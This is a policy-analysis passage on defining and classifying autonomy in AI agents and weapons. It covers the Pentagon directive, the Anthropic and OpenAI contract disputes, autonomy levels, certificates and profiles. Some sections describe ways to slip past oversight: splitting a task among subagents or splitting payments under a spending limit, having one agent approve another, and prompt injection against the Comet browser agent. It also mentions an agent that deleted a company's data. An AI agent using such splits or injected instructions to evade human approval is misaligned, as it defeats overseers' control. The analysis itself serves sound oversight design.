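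The reviewer also has to be free to refuse. An assessor can examine what happened after past rejections, including whether the agent rephrased the request until someone agreed or whether managers reprimanded staff for slowing the work. If reviewers have never rejected a request, the assessor has to plant some that should be rejected to find out whether they would.

If the reviewers fail these tests, a regulator could classify the agent as if it had no approval gate. If they pass, the milder class should apply only up to the workload tested. An engineer who catches 18 of 20 planted requests when reviewing 50 requests a day may catch very few at 1,000.

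## What is being classified: a model, an agent or a whole system

To test whether the engineer really reviews the maintenance agent's deletions, assessors must first agree on what "the agent" is. The company could replace it with several smaller programs, none of which both chooses a server and deletes it. An assessor who looked at each program separately might find nothing autonomous, even though together they would do what the original agent did. Military officials face the same problem when one computer picks a target and another machine strikes it.

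### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's directive applies to weapon systems but leaves the definition of that term to the department's dictionary of military terms. It excludes unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapon systems, and "cyberspace capabilities", however autonomous they are.

The directive's cyberspace exclusion leaves out the military software that most resembles a civilian agent. Suppose a military agent breaks into an enemy network, works out which server supports the air defences and wipes it. The directive's definitions do not apply to this agent, even though it picked a particular target and attacked it without an operator, much as a Harpy does with a radar. It may have used the same commands as the maintenance agent. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists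 cyber operations among the American military's current uses of Claude but does not describe how much the model does unaided.

Exclusion from the directive has a larger effect than exemption from its senior review. An autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy radios can skip the review because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, but its developers still have to follow the directive's rules on testing, controls, and stopping or asking for input. The directive excludes cyber agents, so the developers of one that silenced the same radios would not have to follow those rules, although the law of war would still govern its use.

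Because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, a weapon can fall into none of its classes. Suppose an unarmed reconnaissance drone finds a lorry and sends its position to an armed drone, which destroys the lorry. No person chose the target. The reconnaissance drone is outside the directive because it carries no weapon. The armed drone engages a target but does not select one, so by itself it is not clearly autonomous. It is not semi-autonomous either, because an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's target, and the directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

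Treating the two drones as one system removes the difficulty, because together they select and engage a target without an operator. The Geneva draft makes this reading easier because it describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components.

### Counting the targeting software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the American definition to cover the software that commands drones as well as the drones themselves. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they proposed defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as "the software that commands one and directs the force".

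They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, so it should not matter whether the part that selects targets can fly. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A strike by one small piloted drone can require a crew of three to six, which gives both armies a strong reason to automate the work. Ukraine's Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now combines reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way.

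Bondar and Mande expect software like Delta to take over the choice of targets and weapons, but in the missions they describe, a commander still decides whether to strike. Delta therefore shows where software could make an autonomous decision in future, but it does not already make one.

Their definition would cover the software that links the two drones. But they also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much larger class. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries, translates an intercepted call or predicts cloud cover may contribute to a strike without selecting a target.

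A class that large would group programs that advise with programs that act. It would include both a program that shows a commander three possible targets and waits, and one that sends coordinates straight to a drone. The label "autonomous weapon" would then no longer indicate whether a person had made the decision. Schiff's bill has a similar weakness because it covers weapons that can identify, select "or" engage targets unaided, even if they can do only one of these.

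The number of systems would also be hard to manage. Senior officials would have to approve each one twice, unless it fell under an exemption, and repeat the process whenever its algorithms or targets changed substantially. Delta grew by adding one application after another, so the same few officials might have to review an American equivalent several times a year. They could delay useful software or start approving it without much scrutiny. Some of their questions would also make little sense for some software, such as asking whether a translation program can finish an engagement within a set time and area.

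Both objections apply mainly to the larger class. The narrower definition excludes software that must wait for a person to choose the target but still covers software that selects targets and orders strikes by itself.

### Advice that narrows the choice

Decision-support software, which sorts information and recommends actions to a person, can be harmful even if it falls outside the class. The American military's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, is software for intelligence and targeting.

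Suppose a program of this kind examines 200 vehicles and shows a commander the five it ranks highest, and the commander picks one. The commander has selected a particular target, as the directive requires for a semi-autonomous weapon, but only after the program excluded 195 vehicles. If all five are civilian lorries that the program misclassified as rocket launchers, the commander can avoid the error only by refusing all of them or looking beyond the list.

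The directive's treatment of the program may depend on where it runs. If the program is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's rules on testing and clear displays cover it. If it runs on a separate server, its owner can argue that it is not a weapon system. Just Security notes that AI in the Iran war already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. It adds that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected platforms.

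Officials can regulate AI that gives advice without classifying it as a weapon. In the letter about the directive's update, Gallego asked how the department would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. Gillibrand's bill also lists AI that supports lethal targeting decisions separately from autonomous weapons.

A rule for advisory software could require it to let commanders see the candidates it rejected, and could require a record of how often they choose an option outside its list. If a commander never does so in a thousand decisions, the software may be excellent, or the commander may have stopped checking its suggestions, as critics suspect of the officers who used Lavender.

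### The dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

The boundary also affects companies that sell a model and have little control over what customers build with it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". But Amodei's statement of 26 February 2026 refers to "fully autonomous weapons", which "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

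These phrases do not cover the same systems. A ship's gun that fires by itself while an operator watches is autonomous under the directive, but it probably falls outside Amodei's definition because the operator is still supervising it. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could be broader than either, since warfare is an activity and may include planning software that is never connected to a weapon. But Amodei's statement lists operational planning among the uses of Claude that Anthropic supports.

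Suppose a contractor uses Claude to choose targets and send the targets to drones that strike without human confirmation. Anthropic could say that Claude and the drones together form a fully autonomous weapon. The contractor could answer that Claude only plans and each drone only goes where it is sent. The wording of the restriction on fully autonomous weapons does not settle which is right.

Anthropic would also have trouble finding out that such a system existed. The court's order describes the restriction as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly observe how the department uses the model. A supplier in that position has to rely on the customer's description of the whole system.

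The dispute ended in sanctions, without an agreed definition. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

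The California court ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge to its blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That court found that Hegseth had acted within a supply-chain security law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither court had to decide which weapons are fully autonomous.

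### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published part of it on 28 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is narrower because it bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

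That condition may rarely apply. The directive requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment, but it does not require human control of every weapon. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator keeps control over the choice of targets, but officials can also approve autonomous weapons, which need no operator after activation. If no other law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not seem to prevent OpenAI's system from directing it.

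The verb "direct" is better chosen, because it can cover software that commands a weapon from elsewhere. OpenAI argues less convincingly that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on the device. This is persuasive for a drone that must work after jamming cuts its radio link. But where the link works, a model in a distant data centre could select targets and send them to drones, the arrangement that concerns Bondar and Mande. Cloud hosting alone would not prevent such a use, but OpenAI's other safeguards could detect it, including monitoring software that the company controls and cleared staff who work with the department.

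### When one party can change the definition

When a contract relies on a government definition, the government can change what the contract covers by rewriting that definition. If a revised directive stopped classifying operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, a ban on directing "autonomous weapons" would cover fewer weapons, even though neither the weapons nor the model had changed. If the department instead adopted Bondar and Mande's definition, the same ban would cover more.

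OpenAI says its agreement refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes will not loosen it. The contract does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reply that the citation appears only in a sentence about testing and does not make the 2023 text part of the contract. They read "all lawful purposes" as whatever is lawful when the department uses the system.

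They support this with Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway settled an injury claim by giving a couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the settlement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised savings institutions favourable accounting treatment, which Congress later abolished. The institutions' promise to obey applicable law did not protect them from the new law.

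Howard and Versweyveld are probably right about the published clause, but their cases do not rule out a contract that keeps an old definition. The railway could not honour the passes without breaking the law, whereas a department that may lawfully field a weapon can still promise not to use one supplier's model in it. A contract could therefore copy the 2023 definition into its own text and apply it as a private limit, even if the directive later changes. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise even though the law had changed.

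The government may refuse to sign such a contract. The June memorandum that ordered the directive's update also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

Buyers of civilian agents can make the same drafting mistake. If a hospital's contract bars agents "above Level 3 on the vendor's current scale", the vendor can rewrite Level 3 to include a more autonomous product. The hospital would do better to copy the current scale, with its date, into the contract and list the actions it wants to prevent, such as deleting patient records without a named employee's approval.

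### One model in many products

The model is the easiest unit to classify because it has a name, a version and a developer. But readers would learn little about any particular use from the model's class. Claude, for example, answers questions in a chat window, edits code in Claude Code and powered the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's data.

Even the safeguards differ between versions. According to the California court's order, the commercial Claude's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work.

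Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate covers a combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, not the model alone, and the developer has to renew it if any of these changes. This would stop a vendor from testing an agent with read-only access and then selling it with permission to delete.

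The certificate still requires someone to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Feng and colleagues define an agent as a compound software system with one or more AI models, so a developer could present four cooperating models as one agent or as four separate agents.

### Splitting the task

Many developers now use an orchestrating agent, which divides a job among subagents and combines their results. Suppose the company rebuilds its maintenance agent this way, with four subagents.

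| Subagent | What it does | How it looks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lister | Lists the company's servers | It only reads information |
| Sorter | Marks servers as unused | It selects targets but changes nothing |
| Writer | Writes a script to delete the marked servers | It only produces text |
| Runner | Runs the script | It acts but selects nothing |

The four subagents together delete the same servers as the original agent, still without anyone's approval, but no single subagent both selects a server and deletes it. The split also lowers the rating on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, whose highest level is for a model that creates and runs new code. The Writer only creates the code and the Runner only runs it, so neither reaches that level.

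A company can have good reasons to split a task. If it gives delete permission only to the Runner, an attacker who takes over the Sorter cannot delete a server directly. If the Runner also rejects every command aimed at a production server, the whole system can do less without a person and may belong in a milder class. An assessor should therefore compare what the system can complete without a person before and after the split, and ignore the number of parts.

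Agents could evade spending limits in the same way. Under a $1,000 limit like the one in Reavis's proposal, an orchestrating agent could divide a $4,800 invoice into five payments of $960 and give each to a different subagent. American banking law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. A limit for agents would similarly have to apply to the total for a task or a day, however many agents share the work.

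### When one agent approves another

Adding a supervisor can also lower an agent's class, even if the supervisor is software. The directive's operator must be a person, but Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user.

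Suppose an engineer tells agent A to clear out unused servers, and A gives the job to agent B. B picks server 14 and asks A for permission to delete it. A approves, and B deletes the server. No human saw B's request. After assigning the job, the engineer could have read the log and pressed an emergency stop but had no other part in the work.

| Rule | B by itself | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
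| Feng and colleagues | L4, because A is B's approver | L5, because the engineer only observes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | A.3, because B needs A's input for critical decisions | A.4, because the pair does the whole job alone |
| Reavis | Level 4, because no human authorises the deletion | Level 4, for the same reason |
| The directive's test, applied to servers | Autonomous, because no person picked server 14 | Autonomous, for the same reason |

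An assessor who looks at B alone will give it a lower level on the two scales that allow software to be a supervisor. (In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the principal can be a person or a system.) Under the two rules that require a human supervisor, B's classification is the same whether or not the assessor looks at it alone.

Feng and colleagues' label is still useful to engineers, who need to know that B will stop and wait for an answer. They also use the levels to predict which agents will work well together. In a group of only L1 agents, all would wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. But a customer who buys B may read "user as an approver" and wrongly assume that a person approves its actions. Under this scale, A is L5 because its own user only observes, but a vendor that sells only B has no need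 to mention A.

A's approval may still prevent mistakes. If A checks an ownership record that B did not use, it may catch a wrong deletion faster than a tired engineer would. The check will help less if A runs on the same model as B and relies on the same inventory. In either case, A's check is verification, so it does not lower the pair's class.

Requiring a human supervisor does not solve every case. Suppose A picks server 14 and B deletes only what A names. B by itself resembles the armed drone that strikes whatever the reconnaissance drone sends it. Neither a person nor B chose the target, so B fits neither of the directive's main classes. An assessor has to look at A and B together to see that the deletion was autonomous.

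### Working back from the effect

The system boundary that leaves the least room for splitting runs from the effect back to a person. An assessor takes one consequential action, such as deleting server 14, and looks for the nearest person who chose that server or had to approve its deletion. Everything between that person's decision and the deletion counts as one system. If no person made such a decision, the system includes everything back to the original instruction.

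In the example, the assessor traces the deletion back to B, then to A, then to the engineer. The engineer chose only a kind of server, so A and B together form an autonomous system. Adding ten more agents between A and B would lengthen the chain without changing its class. By the same method, the two drones are one autonomous weapon. The method could also be used to classify the cyber agent that wipes an enemy server if officials removed the directive's exclusion.

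This boundary also answers the objection that the class would become too large. A translation program or weather forecast stays outside an autonomous system if a person later chooses the particular target. So does the program that shows a commander five of 200 vehicles, but only if the commander makes a real choice. If the commander approves whatever is at the top of the list, the assessor should disregard that approval and keep tracing back, as with an engineer who fails the test with planted errors.

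The method takes more work than classifying a model or reading a certificate, because the assessor needs records from every program in the chain, and these programs may belong to different companies. A travel company's agent might ask an airline's agent to cancel a booking, and the airline might refuse to say whether an employee saw the request. A regulator could assume that no employee saw it unless there is evidence otherwise. If the travel company wanted the airline's reviewer to count as human oversight, it would have to obtain the records before connecting the two agents.

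## One level or several separate answers

An assessor who has traced a maintenance agent's deletion back to the nearest person who chose the server knows which programs took part, who picked the server, what that person checked and how long anyone had to stop the deletion. A scale of autonomy levels reduces these answers to one number. In 2012, military advisers told the Pentagon to give up such scales, and most of their reasons apply to AI agents too.

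### The case against levels

In July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued its directive, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. A task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they gave designers little help.

One objection was that a machine does several things at once and may be at a different level of autonomy for each. A drone may follow its route by itself while a pilot operates the camera and a commander decides whether to fire. The division of work also changes during a mission, for example when the drone loses its radio link and flies home unaided. Similarly, the maintenance agent chooses servers without help but depends on the engineer for a missing password.

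The task force also objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than the people working with it. The military services had turned levels into development plans, with the next level as the goal. This produced brittle designs that needed extra staff to work around their gaps. According to the task force, many of these plans were based on a misreading of Thomas Sheridan's early work, which offered terms for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment. Sheridan had not meant it as a ranking of whole vehicles.

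Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers ask three questions about each design: which tasks the machine takes over from each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander; how that division changes over a mission; and what the automation makes worse. For example, software that gives more precise results in familiar situations may fail more easily in new ones. The Pentagon research plan *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated this advice.

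The Board was advising designers and buyers, however. Its three views can help an engineer decide what to automate, but an official can't use them to determine whether a weapon needs senior approval, so the directive needed categories.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explain why some categories work better than others by separating three things that people call autonomy: the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the decision it automates. These vary independently. A mine and a toaster are both simple devices that work without a human once someone has set them, but the mine automates a decision that can kill a person rather than burn bread. In an office, a ten-line script that deletes old accounts every night may need more supervision than a sophisticated agent that suggests meeting times.

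Scharre and Horowitz then sort weapons on the usual kind of scale, by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, but they apply it to a single function, selecting and engaging specific targets. A scale is much easier to interpret when everyone knows which function it describes. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls "full autonomy" meaningless for the same reason, since even a self-driving car leaves the choice of destination to a person.

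In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, engineers who study how people work with machines, raise a further doubt about whether level frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide design.

### What a single level is good for

A single level is easy to communicate, use in purchasing decisions and write into a rule. A company can tell its purchasing staff not to buy anything above Level 3 without approval, and they can follow this without knowing how an agent works. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* makes a similar point about Scharre and Horowitz's categories, which let planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat different weapons differently.

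*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Haining Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives the best practical argument for levels. The company's reviewers include legal and risk staff as well as engineers, and they may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. Zheng's team therefore chose five levels of permitted autonomy with short descriptions, from "hands on" at A1 to "mind off" at A5. They expect most of the company's agents to operate at A1 to A3.

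Their A3 also groups together agents with different safeguards, because it requires an action to have human approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the damage. One A3 agent may wait for a person's approval before every action, while another acts alone and relies on an undo function. Both are "eyes on", but the company using the first has to worry about careless approvals, and the company using the second about whether anyone will notice a mistake before the undo period ends.

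Levels can also be hard to communicate. Car makers have used the SAE scale for years, yet *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* cites research showing that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do. The paper proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

A rule can also combine several answers into a clear yes or no without assigning a single level. The Pentagon's base-defence exemption from senior review applies only if an operator can stop the weapon and the weapon engages only equipment.

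### Having someone else assign the class

A maker that classifies its own agent has a reason to choose the mildest classification, whether that is a single level or a set of answers. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal for autonomy certificates, an outside body would decide instead. That body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, the issuer would grant a certificate that other developers and agents could read; otherwise it would ask for a revised agent or a better case. Minor updates to the agent could go through a faster renewal.

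A claim of "no higher" is difficult to prove. Suppose an agent must consult its user before every payment, and it does so in all 300 test tasks. An agent that skipped the consultation 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. If the tests resemble real work, the issuer could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but an agent that made 10,000 payments a month could still skip about 100 consultations.

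A certificate would not measure danger well either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money alone (L5) and one that needs a simple approval to do so (L4) carry similar risks. A certificate based on their assisted test could also understate the danger of an unreliable agent that never consults anyone.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose reading the code instead. Their method scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the program coordinates its agents, when it consults a human, and what people can observe. An assessor looks for particular settings in the code, such as the one in the AutoGen framework that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at the end, or never.

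Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight received the highest score for actions, usually because they could run code. Seven received the highest score for human involvement because their agents could run without consulting the user. On inspection, the researchers also found that one application, Composio, consistently overrode AutoGen's default and ran code outside its protected container, which a customer could easily miss in a demonstration.

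To measure how well the raters agreed, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.65 for human involvement and only 0.30 for actions. The low figure partly reflects how similar the applications were. If the raters' individual scores had the same split as the final ones, with eight at the highest level and two at the middle level, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78 per cent of the time. Even so, the raters had the most trouble judging what an agent can do, which is the first thing most regulators would want to know. Developers can add their own tools or combine frameworks, which makes the possible actions hard to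 list.

Some of the most important facts are not in the code. An inspector could see from the code that the maintenance agent runs scripts without asking first, but not what its passwords allow it to do, because the hosting company stores those permissions. Reading the code of the agent that deleted PocketOS's data would not have revealed that a token for managing web domains could also delete storage. Code also doesn't show whether a user reads the requests that appear on the screen.

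Access is another obstacle. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products in their index were fully closed source, so an outsider could not score them this way. When they asked developers to correct the entries, only four sent substantive comments. Developers would need to cooperate with a certificate issuer if customers insisted on certificates.

Neither method covers what happens after release. An assessor could use code to find risky defaults and private tests to see how the agent treats its user, but would still need logs to learn how customers use it. Based on its February study, Anthropic similarly called for new ways to monitor agents once people are using them.

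### Three autonomy profiles

An outside assessor could fill in an autonomy profile instead of assigning a level. The table shows profiles for the maintenance agent and two other imaginary agents. In the table, the maintenance agent has no approval gate, and its host deletes servers immediately.

The research assistant writes a report on a company's energy costs. It can read public websites and a folder of electricity bills, works for hours without contacting anyone, and saves its report as a new file. The purchasing agent receives a request for 40 office chairs at under $200 each. It chooses a seller, fills the basket, and waits for an employee's approval before paying. ChatGPT Agent has a similar approval step at checkout, according to Staufer and colleagues, while Perplexity's Comet browser agent proceeds by itself once the user starts a task.

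| Question | Maintenance agent | Research assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the system? | The agent, its script and the host's deletion service | The agent, its search tools and the reading folder | The agent, the shop's website and the payment service |
| What does it do unaided? | Finds and deletes servers | Searches, reads and writes a new report | Compares offers and fills a basket |
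| Who selects the target? | The agent | Nobody, because it changes nothing that already exists | The agent proposes a seller and product, and an employee approves them |
| What does it verify? | Server names and recent activity, but not the environment | That quotations match their sources | Price and quantity, but not whether the seller is genuine |
| What is the abort window? | 9 seconds | Until someone relies on the report | No deadline before payment, then 30 minutes to cancel |
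| What is the evidence of human judgment? | None for individual servers | The manager reads the report before using it | The employee caught 6 of 20 planted errors |
| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | L4 | L5 | L4 |

The system's boundary comes first because it can change every other answer. If a second program read the energy report and automatically switched the company to a cheaper supplier, the system would include that program. The system would then have a target, the supply contract, and the manager might not see the report until the contract had changed.

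An assessor would also have to test a claim that an agent only reads before accepting that it affects nothing. In 2025, security researchers found that attackers could use malicious web pages to give Comet instructions and specially written web addresses to extract data from services connected to it. A research assistant that reads both the open web and private files might likewise send the private information to an attacker.

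The row on unaided work may need more detail for a real product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. If the two kinds were equally common, users would make 45 per cent of all decisions, and that single figure would hide the difference between planning and execution.

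### Where the profile and the level disagree

The research assistant has the highest level of the three because its user only observes. A rule that required senior approval for L5 agents would apply to the research assistant but not to the other two, even though they can delete a server or spend $8,000.

The other two agents are both at Feng and colleagues' L4, but for different reasons. The maintenance agent contacts the engineer when it gets stuck, and the purchasing agent contacts the employee before it pays. Only the purchasing agent gives a person a chance to prevent the irreversible step.

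That chance is worth less than it appears, because the employee missed 14 of the 20 planted errors. A regulator that disregards approvals by reviewers who fail such a test would treat the purchasing agent as selecting the seller and paying on its own. Neither the level nor the presence of an approval gate would show this.

Adding a second scale fixes part of the problem. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels so that an L4 agent must pause before consequential actions. They also add five levels of agency, which describe what an agent can perceive and affect. An agent that can only read outside sources is at agency L3, while one that can make payments or other changes that are hard to undo is at L5. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a person's approval does not make a payment easier to reverse.

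On these scales, the research assistant is at autonomy L5 and agency L3, the purchasing agent is at L4 and L5, and the maintenance agent is at L5 on both. The maintenance agent comes first however someone combines the scales, but the order of the other two depends on the weights. If autonomy has weight *w* and agency has weight 1 − *w*, the research assistant ranks above the purchasing agent only when:

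5*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 2/3

Nothing about the agents determines how much weight each scale should get in the sum. The sum also assumes that each step on a scale is the same size, which nobody has shown. Safin and Balta don't combine the scales this way. They argue that an agent with more autonomy should generally have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct it. They consider two designs viable even under strict rules: an unattended agent that only reads and reports, and a powerful tool that a person triggers step by step.

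A regulator could write a rule directly from the profile that requires a tested human approval if an agent selects the target and staff cannot reliably stop the action in time. The research assistant passes as long as it affects nothing. The maintenance agent fails because it has no approval gate. The purchasing agent fails because its reviewer did badly, and the 30-minute cancellation window helps only if someone notices the mistake.

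Profiles take longer to complete than levels and contain more answers that can become outdated. They also give vendors more opportunities to exaggerate, such as by saying an agent "verifies every order" when it checks only the price. Each answer therefore needs a date, the evidence for it and the name of whoever collected that evidence. A company with hundreds of low-risk agents might reasonably use levels for most of them and complete profiles only for those that can delete, pay, publish or send.

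### Open-ended tasks and untrained users

Most questions in the profile come from rules written for weapons. A weapon has a narrow function and is meant to destroy or disable something, so the choice of target matters every time it engages one. An agent may select thousands of things in a day, most of them harmless, so a question about what it selects also needs a test of consequences. Without that test, an agent that picks a font and an agent that picks a server to delete could end up in the same class.

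The directive's division of weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous depends on this narrowness, which makes clear which act "select and engage" refers to. An assessor has to classify an agent with a command line separately for each kind of consequential action. Asking who picked the target does not depend on narrowness, since the question has an answer for a payment as well as for a missile.

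Testing depends heavily on a system having a narrow function. Engineers can test a Harpy against the radars in its library, but nobody can list everything that users will ask of a general-purpose agent. A company can regain some of this advantage by restricting the agent. An agent that can delete only servers in the test account has a function almost as narrow as a weapon's, and testers can cover it fairly well.

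The contrast in training is weaker than it first appears. The Defense Science Board found that American forces had often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, because commanders needed the systems urgently. Troops used many of them in ways their engineers had not expected, and the systems then in use had bypassed formal testing. The Pentagon's directive sets training requirements, but armies at war may not meet them.

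Civilian users vary even more. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Claude rated each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went badly for other reasons might have made its user look less expert. The study also measured success at tasks rather than the ability to notice a dangerous command.

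Expertise here meant knowledge of the task. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions, compared with about 26 per cent for people in other occupations. A rule that allowed only programmers to supervise agents would therefore exclude many capable users. For example, an accountant may be the best person to check an agent that reconciles accounts.

The directive's allowance for homing missiles relies on trained operators, whose tactics have to keep other ships out of the seeker's view. An equivalent rule for agents would rely on users to word their instructions carefully, which is too much to expect of someone using an agent for the first time. Human approval also depends on training. The abort window does not vary with training, but the time people need to understand an alert does, so a window long enough for an experienced engineer may be too short for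 a new user.

### Orders, law and updates

If an army commander orders a unit to use a drone only on targets an operator has picked, the order has some force because the army can discipline anyone who disobeys. This makes "intended use" a more reasonable basis for classification in an army than among strangers.

A similar arrangement can work inside a large company. ExxonMobil has a review process and trained AI risk advisers, and it can hold employees to the level it assigns. Authority is more divided when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third configures it. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect how the model behaves.

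Instructions alone don't fill this gap. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an expenses agent that might be instructed to flag anything over $100. If the customer can edit that instruction, the vendor's intention doesn't guarantee that the agent will flag those expenses. Definitions based on intent, and rules that send systems to a senior official, therefore depend on a chain of command. Asking what the agent's credentials allow works without one, because the answer is the same whoever gives the orders.

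The law of war also supports the military definitions. It applies to a strike whether the weapon is autonomous, semi-autonomous or outside the directive, so some protections remain even if the weapon is misclassified. It also gives some meaning to "appropriate levels of human judgment", since commanders must still distinguish civilians from military targets. Civilian agents fall under contract, property, privacy and computer crime law, but no single body of law sets out what an agent must check before it acts. A civilian rule that used the word "appropriate" would need its own minimum checks.

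Verification can be easier in civilian settings. An ownership record can often show whether a server belongs to a company, while a soldier may have only a blurred image from which to judge whether a lorry is military. The duty to check before acting therefore transfers well to civilian agents, even though the legal test does not.

Software updates cause more trouble. The directive requires a new review when changes take a weapon outside its earlier approval, which suits equipment that changes slowly. Suppose an agent's developer releases a substantial update every four weeks and an outside assessor needs three weeks to examine it. If customers install each update immediately, they use an assessed version for only one week in four. If they wait for the assessment, they use only assessed versions but get each improvement and security fix three weeks late.

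A definition tied to a particular model or benchmark score would go out of date in the same way. ExxonMobil's framework avoids this by basing its levels on observable behaviour and authority to make decisions. After an update, an assessor can still ask "Who selected the server?" but has to check whether the old answer is still true. Some checks, such as whether the agent's credentials still exclude production servers, can run automatically with every release. Testing whether a reviewer catches planted errors takes people and time, so a company might repeat it only when an update changes what the reviewer sees or how many requests arrive.
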